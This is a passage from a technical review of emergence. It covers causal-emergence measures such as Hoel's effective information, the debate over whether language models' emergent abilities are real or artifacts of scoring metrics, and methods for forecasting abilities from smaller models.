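Hoel's rule is to choose the merging of states with the most effective information. If no merging has more than the micro description, there is no causal emergence. For example, a system that cycles through four states in a fixed order has 2 bits of effective information. Merging any of them leaves at most three states, which allow at most 1.58 bits.

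In the bottom row of the table, an instruction to put the system into "3 or 4" is ambiguous, because the system leaves the pair two times out of three from state 3 but never from state 4. Hoel averages over the two, so the macro model gives the system a 2/3 chance of being in the pair after one step. After two steps, the macro model puts that chance at 56%, while the micro rules give 67%. *Causal Emergence* (2022) criticizes Hoel's account for allowing both ambiguous interventions and macro models whose predictions depend on whether one merges the states before or after letting time pass.

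Hoel's rule avoids the bad merging in this example, but it doesn't always. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) describes a three-state system in which the merging with the most effective information combines states that behave differently, and merging before a time step gives a different result from merging after it.

### Where does the extra information come from?

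*Causal Emergence* also objects to the equal probabilities, which come from the investigator, not the system. In the four-state example, they account for the entire gain. The micro calculation assigns each state a probability of 1/4, while the macro calculation assigns each macro state 1/2, which doubles the probability of state 4.

If both calculations use the macro probabilities (1/2 for state 4 and 1/6 for each of the others), both give 1 bit. If both use 1/4 for every micro state, both give 0.81 bits. Neither comparison shows a gain, because merging states can never increase the information if the probabilities of the micro states stay the same.

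The probabilities that the system shows when nobody interferes would be useless here. A system that starts in state 4 stays there, and one that starts elsewhere never reaches it, so an observer would get zero bits in either case. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) makes the general point that relying on observed frequencies gives up what one gains by intervening. The investigator therefore has to choose another distribution.

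Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that a theory of causal emergence shouldn't depend on this choice. He still recommends equal probabilities at each level, because otherwise someone studying a light switch and a bulb would have to weight their states by numbers of atoms. But he replaces effective information with *determinism* plus *specificity*, minus 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors.

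With equal probabilities at each level, the new score in the four-state example rises from 0.41 to 1 when states 1, 2 and 3 merge. If each original state keeps a probability of 1/4, it still rises, from 0.41 to 0.81. Hoel reports that such gains can survive even with observed probabilities at both levels. The algebra shows why the score is less sensitive to the choice:

$$\text{determinism}+\text{specificity}-1=\frac{I}{\log_2 n}$$

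where $I$ is the information in bits that a state gives about the next one. When the probabilities stay fixed, merging leaves $I$ at 0.81 bits but lowers the maximum, $\log_2 n$, from 2 bits to 1. The new score therefore measures how much of its maximum a description achieves, while effective information measures how much it conveys in total. A reader who objected that merging adds no information could still object.

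Hoel's two measures can disagree. One of his examples has eight states in two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it is in. Effective information, the older measure, is 1 bit whether or not each group is merged into a single state, so by that measure there is no causal emergence. Merging the groups raises the newer measure from 0.33 to 1. Hoel takes this as evidence that the older measure missed real cases, but that conclusion assumes that the newer one correctly identifies real cases.

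Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, now compare every possible way of merging the states instead of looking for a single best level. Eight states give 4,140 possible descriptions. Each description gets credit for its gain over the best description below it. In the four-state example, merging just two of the mixing states would get credit for about 0.17, and merging all three for another 0.42. To use the method, a researcher must already know every transition probability at the micro level.

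Even if everyone accepts the numbers, a philosophical objection remains. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, points out that every intervention on a macro state is also an intervention on a micro state. Putting the system into the merged state, for example, means putting it into state 1, 2 or 3. He concludes that effective information identifies more useful descriptions, not new causal powers. Hoel's examples are all reducible to their micro states, so his calculations can't establish strong emergence.

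### A measure based on parts

Another measure, which Rosas and colleagues devised, compares a macro variable with the separate parts of the system. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{i}I(Y^i_t;V_{t+1})$$

The first term is the number of bits that the macro variable $V$ gives about its own next value. The sum is the total of the bits that each part $Y^i$ gives about that value. A positive $\Psi$ is enough for causal emergence in this sense, but a negative one doesn't rule it out.

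Suppose the states of the four-state system are the settings of two lamps, and state 4 is "both on". Let $V$ record whether both are on. If all four states are equally common, $V$ gives 0.81 bits about its own next value and each lamp gives 0.31 bits about that value, so $\Psi$ is 0.19. This matches the gain in effective information only by coincidence. If we add a third lamp that always copies the first, it provides no new information, but the sum counts the first lamp's 0.31 bits twice, and $\Psi$ falls to $-0.12$.

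Large systems often contain many parts that carry the same information, which measures of this kind count more than once. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) reports that the measures therefore tend to give negative results even when emergence is present, and proposes versions that correct for the double counting. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* instead tracks how $\Psi$ changes while a network learns, so its method doesn't require $\Psi$ to be positive. Hoel rejects measures based on observed data because their results depend on how varied the data are, even when the mechanism is the same.

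### Same system, different verdicts

The system with three mixing states and the four-state cycle are simple enough to apply all the main definitions by hand.

| Definition | Three mixing states and one fixed state | Four-state cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | No: the rules show at once that the system never moves between the two groups | No: dividing the number of steps by four gives the answer |
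| A macro description that predicts (Rizi) | Yes: each group predicts itself | Yes: with opposite states merged, the two pairs alternate |
| Effective information (Hoel) | Yes: it rises from 0.81 bits to 1 | No: every merging loses some of the original 2 bits |
| Determinism and specificity (Hoel) | Yes: the score rises from 0.41 to 1 | No: the score is already 1 |

These verdicts concern the movement between groups in the mixing system and between pairs in the cycle. Someone can consistently accept all four definitions and every entry, because the definitions are about different properties. The mixing system is easy to predict at the macro level, which counts against emergence for Bedau and in favour of it for Rizi. The cycle has a good macro description, but it does not count as emergent under Hoel's measures because its micro description was already free of noise and overlap. Krakauer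 and colleagues would probably not call either system emergent, because neither learns or reorganizes itself as it grows.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, compare several quantitative theories and conclude that their criteria can rank the same system differently. They propose that every claim of emergence should name both how the system's parts are merged and which property is supposed to improve. In one of their examples, merging the 450 nodes of a network into nine communities raises three measures of how closely connected the network is. In a second network of the same size, whose communities form a ring, all three measures fall. Merging the same number of nodes can therefore lead to different verdicts, and even the best available merging may be worse than the original description.

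The verdicts are less certain for the Game of Life. The R pentomino's limited growth is weakly emergent as far as anyone knows. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found that simple macro models of the game predicted its large-scale behaviour well, but only after he fitted them to simulations. A model meant to derive the large-scale behaviour from the rules failed. The fitted models support emergence in Rizi's sense. The failed model gives some support to weak emergence, although a better derivation might still succeed. Hoel's measures could in principle apply too, because many Life patterns lead to the same successor and merging them could remove that overlap. But even a five-by-five grid has about 33.6 million states, so nobody could compare every way of merging them.

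## Are the emergent abilities of language models real?

The answer depends on the definition of emergence. Wei and colleagues require only that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack, and many abilities meet that condition. Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that emergent abilities might be a mirage, defined them more narrowly as "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs as a function of model scale". An ability that is absent in small models and improves steadily with scale is therefore emergent by the first definition but not by the second.

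The dispute is only partly about the word "emergent", though. Without the word, the two sides could still disagree about whether a score would jump under a different metric (the rule that turns a model's answers into a score), whether anyone could have predicted the jump, and whether anything inside the model changed abruptly. Experiments since 2023 bear on all three questions, and their results don't all favour the same side.

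### What Wei and colleagues observed

Arithmetic is the best-known case. In Krakauer and colleagues' example, GPT-3 got 1% of three-digit additions right with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on a broader test that also included subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA did until it had 68 billion.

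The model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, as Wei and colleagues said. For example, researchers first found that training models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters. Others soon got similar results with 11 billion parameters by using a different model design.

The answer also depends on what counts as having the ability. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the size at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge in GPT-3, although a model of that size got 92% of the additions wrong. If having the ability meant being accurate enough to use as a calculator, the size would be much larger.

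Wei and colleagues' warning about all-or-nothing scoring already contained the main idea behind the later criticism. They therefore also measured the loss on six of the tasks. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text, and it improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance.

But they thought the choice of metric was "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose an option and has no intermediate steps to get right.

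### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the warning into a mathematical model. Language models produce text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$\text{loss}(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha<0$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is $p=e^{-\text{loss}}$. If an answer has $k$ tokens and mistakes are independent, then

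$$P(\text{whole answer correct})=p^k,\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens}=k(1-p)$$

The table applies this to answers with five tokens. The last column assumes, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is $-0.5$.

| Chance that each token is correct | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens | Relative model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 | about 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 | about 180 |

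Both columns describe the same answers. The smallest model can hardly do the task when scored by exact match, and the largest usually can. Counting wrong tokens instead shows that the smallest model already gets half of each answer right and that larger models make fewer and fewer mistakes.

A small test makes the contrast greater. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 will get all five right 0.24% of the time. On a 100-question test, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, and a researcher might conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

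The published addition scores are compatible with this explanation. If every answer had three digits and mistakes were independent, exact-match scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. Exact match rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the two smaller models and by 19 points per doubling after that. The implied share of correct digits rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so its growth slows.

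This calculation assumes that mistakes in different digits are independent, so it can't show that the digits really improved in that way. A model that has not learned to carry, for instance, may get several digits wrong for the same reason. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, but they also tested the explanation on real answers.

### Rescoring the same answers

The experiments used the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits.

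Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the improvement was smooth. When they asked many more questions, even the small models got answers entirely right more often than by chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula $p^k$ implies.

This is good evidence about those two tasks, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The evidence that progress was smooth is weaker, because the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and we can't tell from four points what happens in a gap of that size.

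Schaeffer and colleagues also answered the point about classification. On a multiple-choice question, the usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If there are two options and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. LaMDA's sudden gains on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

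So a metric can produce a jump even on a task with only one step. But the score on a whole test will jump only if many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same model size, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they would.

Schaeffer and colleagues used image models to show that a metric can create emergence where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a cut-off. With some cut-offs, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Other networks seemed to learn abruptly to recognize handwritten characters when they scored a set of characters as correct only if the network recognized every character in it.

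These experiments show that a metric can produce such jumps, but not that metrics produced most of the jumps in language models. To test that, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed the BIG-Bench tests. In a list that Wei had compiled by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 main metrics. Two of those metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of these abilities.

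That percentage is not decisive, because it also depends on how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics. If they had produced 92% of its results, they would account for about 92% of the emergent cases even if the choice of metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and that most metrics show no emergence at all.

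The other cases, fewer than 8%, appeared under a different metric to begin with. The figure does not mean that they survived a change of metric, although Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) seem to read it that way in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* when they write that 8% of such tasks "remain emergent".

### The emergence score

To search all 39 metrics for possible cases, Schaeffer and colleagues took a formula from the BIG-Bench paper. If models in order of size have results $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the emergence score is

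$$E=\pm\frac{\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The sign is positive if the model with the best result is larger than the model with the worst. The formula divides the total change by the size of a typical step from one model to the next.

Suppose four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the median of their squares is 100, whose square root is 10. Dividing the total change of 85 points by 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. The score is this low because the typical step was fairly large. If the first three models had scored 5%, 6% and 7%, the typical step would have been 1 point and the emergence score 85.

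When Schaeffer and colleagues report the survey, they don't give a cut-off above which a score counts as emergence. The axis on their chart of BIG-Bench scores runs to 600, so 8.5 would be near the bottom.

A cut-off would be hard to choose, because the score depends on how many models someone tests. If every step is the same size, $n$ models have a score of $n-1$. Ten models that improve at a steady rate therefore score 9, slightly more than the four models above, one of which improved by 70 points. The three results for GPT-3's addition (1%, 8% and 80%) score only about 1.5, while three models that improve at a steady rate score 2. Adding the smaller versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on addition, would raise the score a lot.

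The score also does not reflect how large the total change is. Results of 50%, 50.1%, 50% and 52% have an emergence score of 20, although the best model is only 2 points better than the worst. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the score "only suggests emergence", so they also used the list Wei had compiled by hand.

### Replies to the metric argument

Wei replied in 2023 that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful to them than −2.591, even though it is closer. This is a good reason to care about the jump, but it doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because steady improvement in a model's underlying performance can make it useful quite suddenly.

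The reply was stronger in pointing out that changing the metric doesn't always remove the jump. On a task of transliterating words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, which linguists use to write down speech sounds, the loss itself had a large kink. Several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also rose sharply at the same model size as exact match did.

Wei also pointed to tasks on which models get worse over several sizes and then suddenly much better. The simple model can't produce this pattern, because if a larger model is more likely to get each token right, it is also more likely to get the whole answer right, so the exact-match score can never fall.

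Prediction was another point of disagreement. A smooth curve drawn after testing the large model doesn't show that its scores could have been forecast. Wei wrote that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could forecast exact-match scores, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

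Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim before publication, to one that Wei could mostly have agreed with. In the first version of their paper, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some" and added that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also accepted that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric.

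Stanford HAI's article publicizing the work, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), went further in denying emergence. It opened by reporting that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". That claim concerns a much older sense of emergence, which changing a metric can't test. No single parameter of GPT-3 can add two numbers, whether the model's ability to add appeared suddenly or gradually.

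### Luck and sudden success

Most of the evidence in this argument came from one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one task, the models trained on adding numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on numbers with 40. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups, one that could often do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

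An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 0%, and that a run's chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises gradually, from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. But a laboratory that trains only one model of each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single leap from 0% to 90%.

Zhao and colleagues similarly found that as the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. In a similar task that involved counting, they could pick one seed for which the ability seemed to emerge suddenly and another for which it improved almost in a straight line.

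They also checked whether exact match had created the two groups. They recorded the loss on each answer's worst token instead of marking the answer right or wrong. This loss changes smoothly if the model's predictions do, but the runs still formed two groups. Each model had either learned the method or not, so smoother metrics don't always remove the gap between groups.

Some abrupt change with size also remained. Models with one or two layers never learned the longer sums well, but a group of runs with three layers was highly successful. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone who trained one model of each size would probably overestimate how large a model has to be to learn these sums.

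The experiment also offers one explanation for scores that fall before they rise. At some sizes in the counting task, larger models did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took an already trained model, the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and reset its last layers to random values. They then trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, repeating the process 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as random guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion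 parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

Random guessing gives 25% on this test, so a score near zero means a model wasn't answering in the right format. Most of the sudden change therefore came from learning to reply with one of the options, and the experiment shows much less about sudden gains in knowledge. The models also split into two groups by their loss on MMLU, but formed only one group by overall training loss.

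In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted two rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other goes by word order alone and moves the first auxiliary. Given "The dog that can swim does bark", the correct rule produces "Does the dog that can swim bark?" and the other produces "Can the dog that swim does bark?" Most models with six layers applied the correct rule every time, but some consistently applied the wrong one.

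### Jumps that remain in the loss

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for sudden changes in how much a model memorizes. They made up biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They then trained models of increasing size on the same mixture. Small models memorized almost nothing, but past a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%.

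The share of biographies in the training text mattered in a similar way. Models with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when these made up 30% of the text, but learned about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, more training barely helped. A smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero.

The transitions that Gu and colleagues found when scoring answers by exact match were also visible in the loss, which suggests that the metric didn't create them here. They also appeared in a simple reasoning task, in which the models had to calculate the slope of a line through two points.

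The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training uses it where it reduces the loss most. Suppose one more unit of capacity reduces the total loss by 2 if it is used for biographies. In a small model, the same unit might reduce the loss by 5 if it is used for web text, so the model doesn't memorize the biographies. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so the reduction from one more unit falls to 4, then 3, then 1.9. Once it is below 2, the model starts to memorize biographies. Raising their share of the training text has the same effect, because memorizing each one then reduces the total loss more.

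Gu and colleagues used this theory to derive how the critical share of biographies depends on model size, and experiments matched the result. The change is therefore predictable, even though it is abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues' definition requires both sharpness and unpredictability, so the change would stop counting as emergent once someone had the theory. It would still count under Wei and colleagues' main definition.

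*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities in more ordinary tests appear only when the overall training loss falls below a certain value, even when measured with continuous metrics.

### A thousand models on a leaderboard

Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, thought that earlier studies had compared too few models, usually no more than 30. They took the results of 1,186 models, with between 10 million and 180 billion parameters, from a public leaderboard that tested each on the same six benchmarks. They grouped the models by size and found that many of the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They concluded that their results challenge assumptions about emergent abilities.

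The benchmarks were relevant, since two of them, MMLU and a test of truthfulness, were also among Wei and colleagues' examples. But a comparison that mixes families of models can hide jumps. Suppose three families each jump from 0% to 90%, the first at 5 billion parameters, the second at 10 billion and the third at 20 billion. Their average rises from 0% to 30%, then 60%, then 90%, which looks much more gradual than the jump in any one family.

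The largest models, those with between 35 and 80 billion parameters, also made up only about 2% of the sample, some 24 models, and a difference can easily fail to be significant in a group that small. The study is better evidence that size alone is a poor guide to what a model can do. More than half of the models shared one basic design, Meta's Llama, and most had received extra training for particular purposes, which can matter as much as size.

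### Changes inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence of a new internal organization, so they would not accept any of these test scores as sufficient. Some such evidence exists, but most of it concerns changes in a single model during training.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before the change, earlier parts of a text improved the models' predictions of later parts by less than 0.15 nats, a unit of loss. Afterwards, they improved them by about 0.4 nats, which makes the correct token roughly 1.5 times as probable. The change coincided with the formation of induction heads, parts of the network that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed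 it.

This is a clear case of internal reorganization, but it fits Wei and colleagues' definition badly. The improvement was about the same in models of different sizes, and only single-layer models lacked the ability.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such changes to the luck that Zhao and colleagues found. It follows models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared sharply, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task. Two models of the same size can therefore differ because only one has learned the right attention pattern.

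Neither result conflicts with a smooth overall loss, because the overall loss averages over all kinds of text. If an ability affects one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.004. A metric can therefore hide a sudden change as well as create one. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis of this kind, that networks learn many separate skills one at a time, and call it very interesting. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses measures such as the vocabulary of a model's output to look for reorganizations that the usual loss curves hide.

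*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims emergence. Researchers should try a continuous score, vary the prompts, and separate easy questions from hard ones, since mixing them can produce an apparent threshold. They should also remove worked examples from the prompt, because the model may be learning the task from them, and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Few of the abilities in the 2022 catalogue have undergone all these checks.

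*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. It treats as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. The answer to whether emergent abilities are real therefore differs between the senses of the word:

| Sense of "emergent" | Are there such abilities? | Evidence |
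|---|---|---|
| Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Yes, many | GPT-3's three-digit addition went from 1% to 80%, though the size required depends on the training and on what counts as "present" |
| Abrupt | Some, but fewer than the 2022 scores suggested | GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic disappeared under token edit distance, while the jumps that Gu and colleagues found remained in the loss; Zhao and colleagues found that a gradual change in the chance of success can look abrupt |
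| Unpredicted | Yes in 2022, but this can change | Wei and colleagues could not forecast the jumps from smaller models' scores, while Gu and colleagues derived how their threshold depends on model size |
| Internally reorganized | Yes in some models, unknown for most of the catalogue | Induction heads form abruptly during training, and some small models gain abilities when they learn particular attention patterns |

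## Can a definition help forecast an ability before it appears?

A definition can help forecast an ability, but so far only one that someone has already named and can test. Language models are well suited to checking this, because researchers can forecast what a larger model will do and then train it. In the most direct attempt to forecast when an ability would appear, researchers predicted at most about four times ahead in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The definitions mostly helped researchers choose what to measure, and the predictions came from curves fitted to weaker models.

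### What counts as a forecast?

Schaeffer and colleagues found metrics under which GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly, but only after the largest model's answers were available. Someone who already knows the result can keep looking for a metric that fits it. If a researcher tries 80 independent metrics, and each has a 5% chance of putting the large model on the small models' trend by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 98%. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a smooth curve found this way is still weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it beforehand.

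In a fair test, before measuring the larger model, researchers therefore choose the metric, the rule for extending the trend and the target, including the score that counts as having the ability. A forecast that GPT-3 would learn three-digit addition at "between 50 and 200 billion parameters" would have been wrong by the standard of Wei and colleagues, who put the ability at 13 billion, but correct if having the ability meant getting most sums right.

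Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, adds two conditions. The test must include cases in which the ability never appears, because a rule that always predicts an ability will never miss one, and only these cases can reveal its false alarms. The forecast must also come early enough to be useful. A rule that detects a jump as it begins may rank models perfectly but leave no time to prepare.

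Researchers can also test a method on models that already exist, as long as the method uses only data from the weaker ones. This is cheaper but less strict, since they may already know how the stronger models performed when they design the method. Most tests so far are of this kind.

### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues replaced model size with pre-training loss in Wei and colleagues' definition. Pre-training loss is the average loss on the general text a model learns from. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Size can mislead, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on more and better text, did better on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

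Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests, but on the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and a set of maths problems in two languages), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored MMLU and the Chinese exam with continuous metrics.

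A threshold like this can give a forecast, because loss itself falls along a fairly predictable curve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with $N$ billion parameters reaches a loss of

$$L(N)=1.7+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The loss is 2.7 at 1 billion parameters and 2.2 at 4 billion, so scores on the four tests should start to rise at 4 billion.

But the forecaster has to know that the threshold is 2.2, and Du and colleagues found it from models that had already passed it. Their 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, all scored close to chance on these four tests. Someone who had only those models could not have used the definition to tell whether the threshold was 2.2 or 1.8. The definition therefore only describes what happens when the first model crosses a threshold, but it can help predict the abilities of later models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues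 acknowledge that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict every ability, and that larger models may not bring any new thresholds.

### Equal loss, different abilities

The condition about using the same text matters. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) further trained Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained mostly on English, to adapt it to Basque. They trained one version only on Basque text and another on text that was one-fifth English. With 13 billion parameters, the two versions ended with almost the same perplexity on Basque, 2.79 without English and 2.82 with it. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Yet the version trained without English scored 35.2% on tests in Basque, while the other scored 42.5%.

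The reason seems to be that the Basque-only models stopped picking up tasks from examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues checked this with puzzles that need no particular language, such as working out from a few examples that the answer is always the largest number in a list. The 7-billion-parameter Basque-only model's score on these puzzles dropped almost to zero within the first few steps of training. The gap on the Basque tests became clear only around step 3,000, so the puzzles could have served as an early warning. Including English in just the first tenth of training prevented most of the damage.

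A developer who changes the training text therefore can't assume that the old threshold still holds. This doesn't refute Du and colleagues, because they kept the text fixed.

Even on the same text, equal loss may be less informative than it sounds. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same perplexity have the same abilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". A researcher can therefore infer that two models are equally able without knowing what either can do.

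Forecasting the loss also takes care. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the curves against larger models. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each size, they couldn't see a reliable trend. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

Predicting test scores from loss is even less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. The pattern could also depend on details of the test. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer options. However, the 39% measures how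 often the curves had a convenient shape, not how often forecasts succeeded. A different formula might predict some of the jumps, and a curve that fits well can still give wrong predictions beyond the data it was fitted to.

### Progress that a flat score hides

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed occasionally. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure called PassUntil to measure such rare successes. The model attempts a question until it answers correctly once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 attempts. The number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts estimates its chance of success.

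Like Schaeffer and colleagues, Hu and colleagues assume that loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the chance of success is

$$P(N)=e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and one with 0.4 billion solves it once in 3,400. An ordinary test would probably give both of them zero. But the two rates are enough to fix the constants, and the formula then predicts a success rate of 0.3% at 1.6 billion parameters and 1.7% at 6.4 billion.

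Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion, first with one curve for each test, then one for each question.

| Test | Actual score | Error with one curve per test | Error with one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (code series) | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
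| Programming (mixed series) | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

The 0.05% error given in the abstract is the best of these eight results. The others are still fairly good, but the forecasts covered only a small increase in size, since the largest model had just 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. The largest model got only 0.26% of the emoji questions right, so on that test Hu and colleagues forecast a small rise in a very low score, long before any jump.

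The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone gives 25% and hides rare successes. It also had trouble with eight tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from a prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, and the other three were so hard that the smallest models gave no usable data. Hu and colleagues call the faster growth "accelerated emergence", so the formula underestimates the abilities that count as emergent under this definition. They fitted a more complicated curve to these tasks afterwards, but they say they can't yet predict them.

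A flat score can also come from two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell before they rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and then rose steadily. If accuracy falls from 25% to 20% on half the questions and rises from 25% to 30% on the other half, the average doesn't move. Splitting the questions reveals both trends, which a forecaster can then work with.

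### Bringing the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked the forecasting question most directly. If every existing model is at chance on a task, at what point will a better one start to succeed? Like Du and colleagues, they used pre-training loss as the yardstick. They describe a model's score by a line that is flat until the loss $L$ falls to some value $E$ and then rises:

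$$\text{score}=A\cdot\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

$A$ is the slope of the rise and $B$ is the score at chance. The aim is to find $E$ without a model that has reached it.

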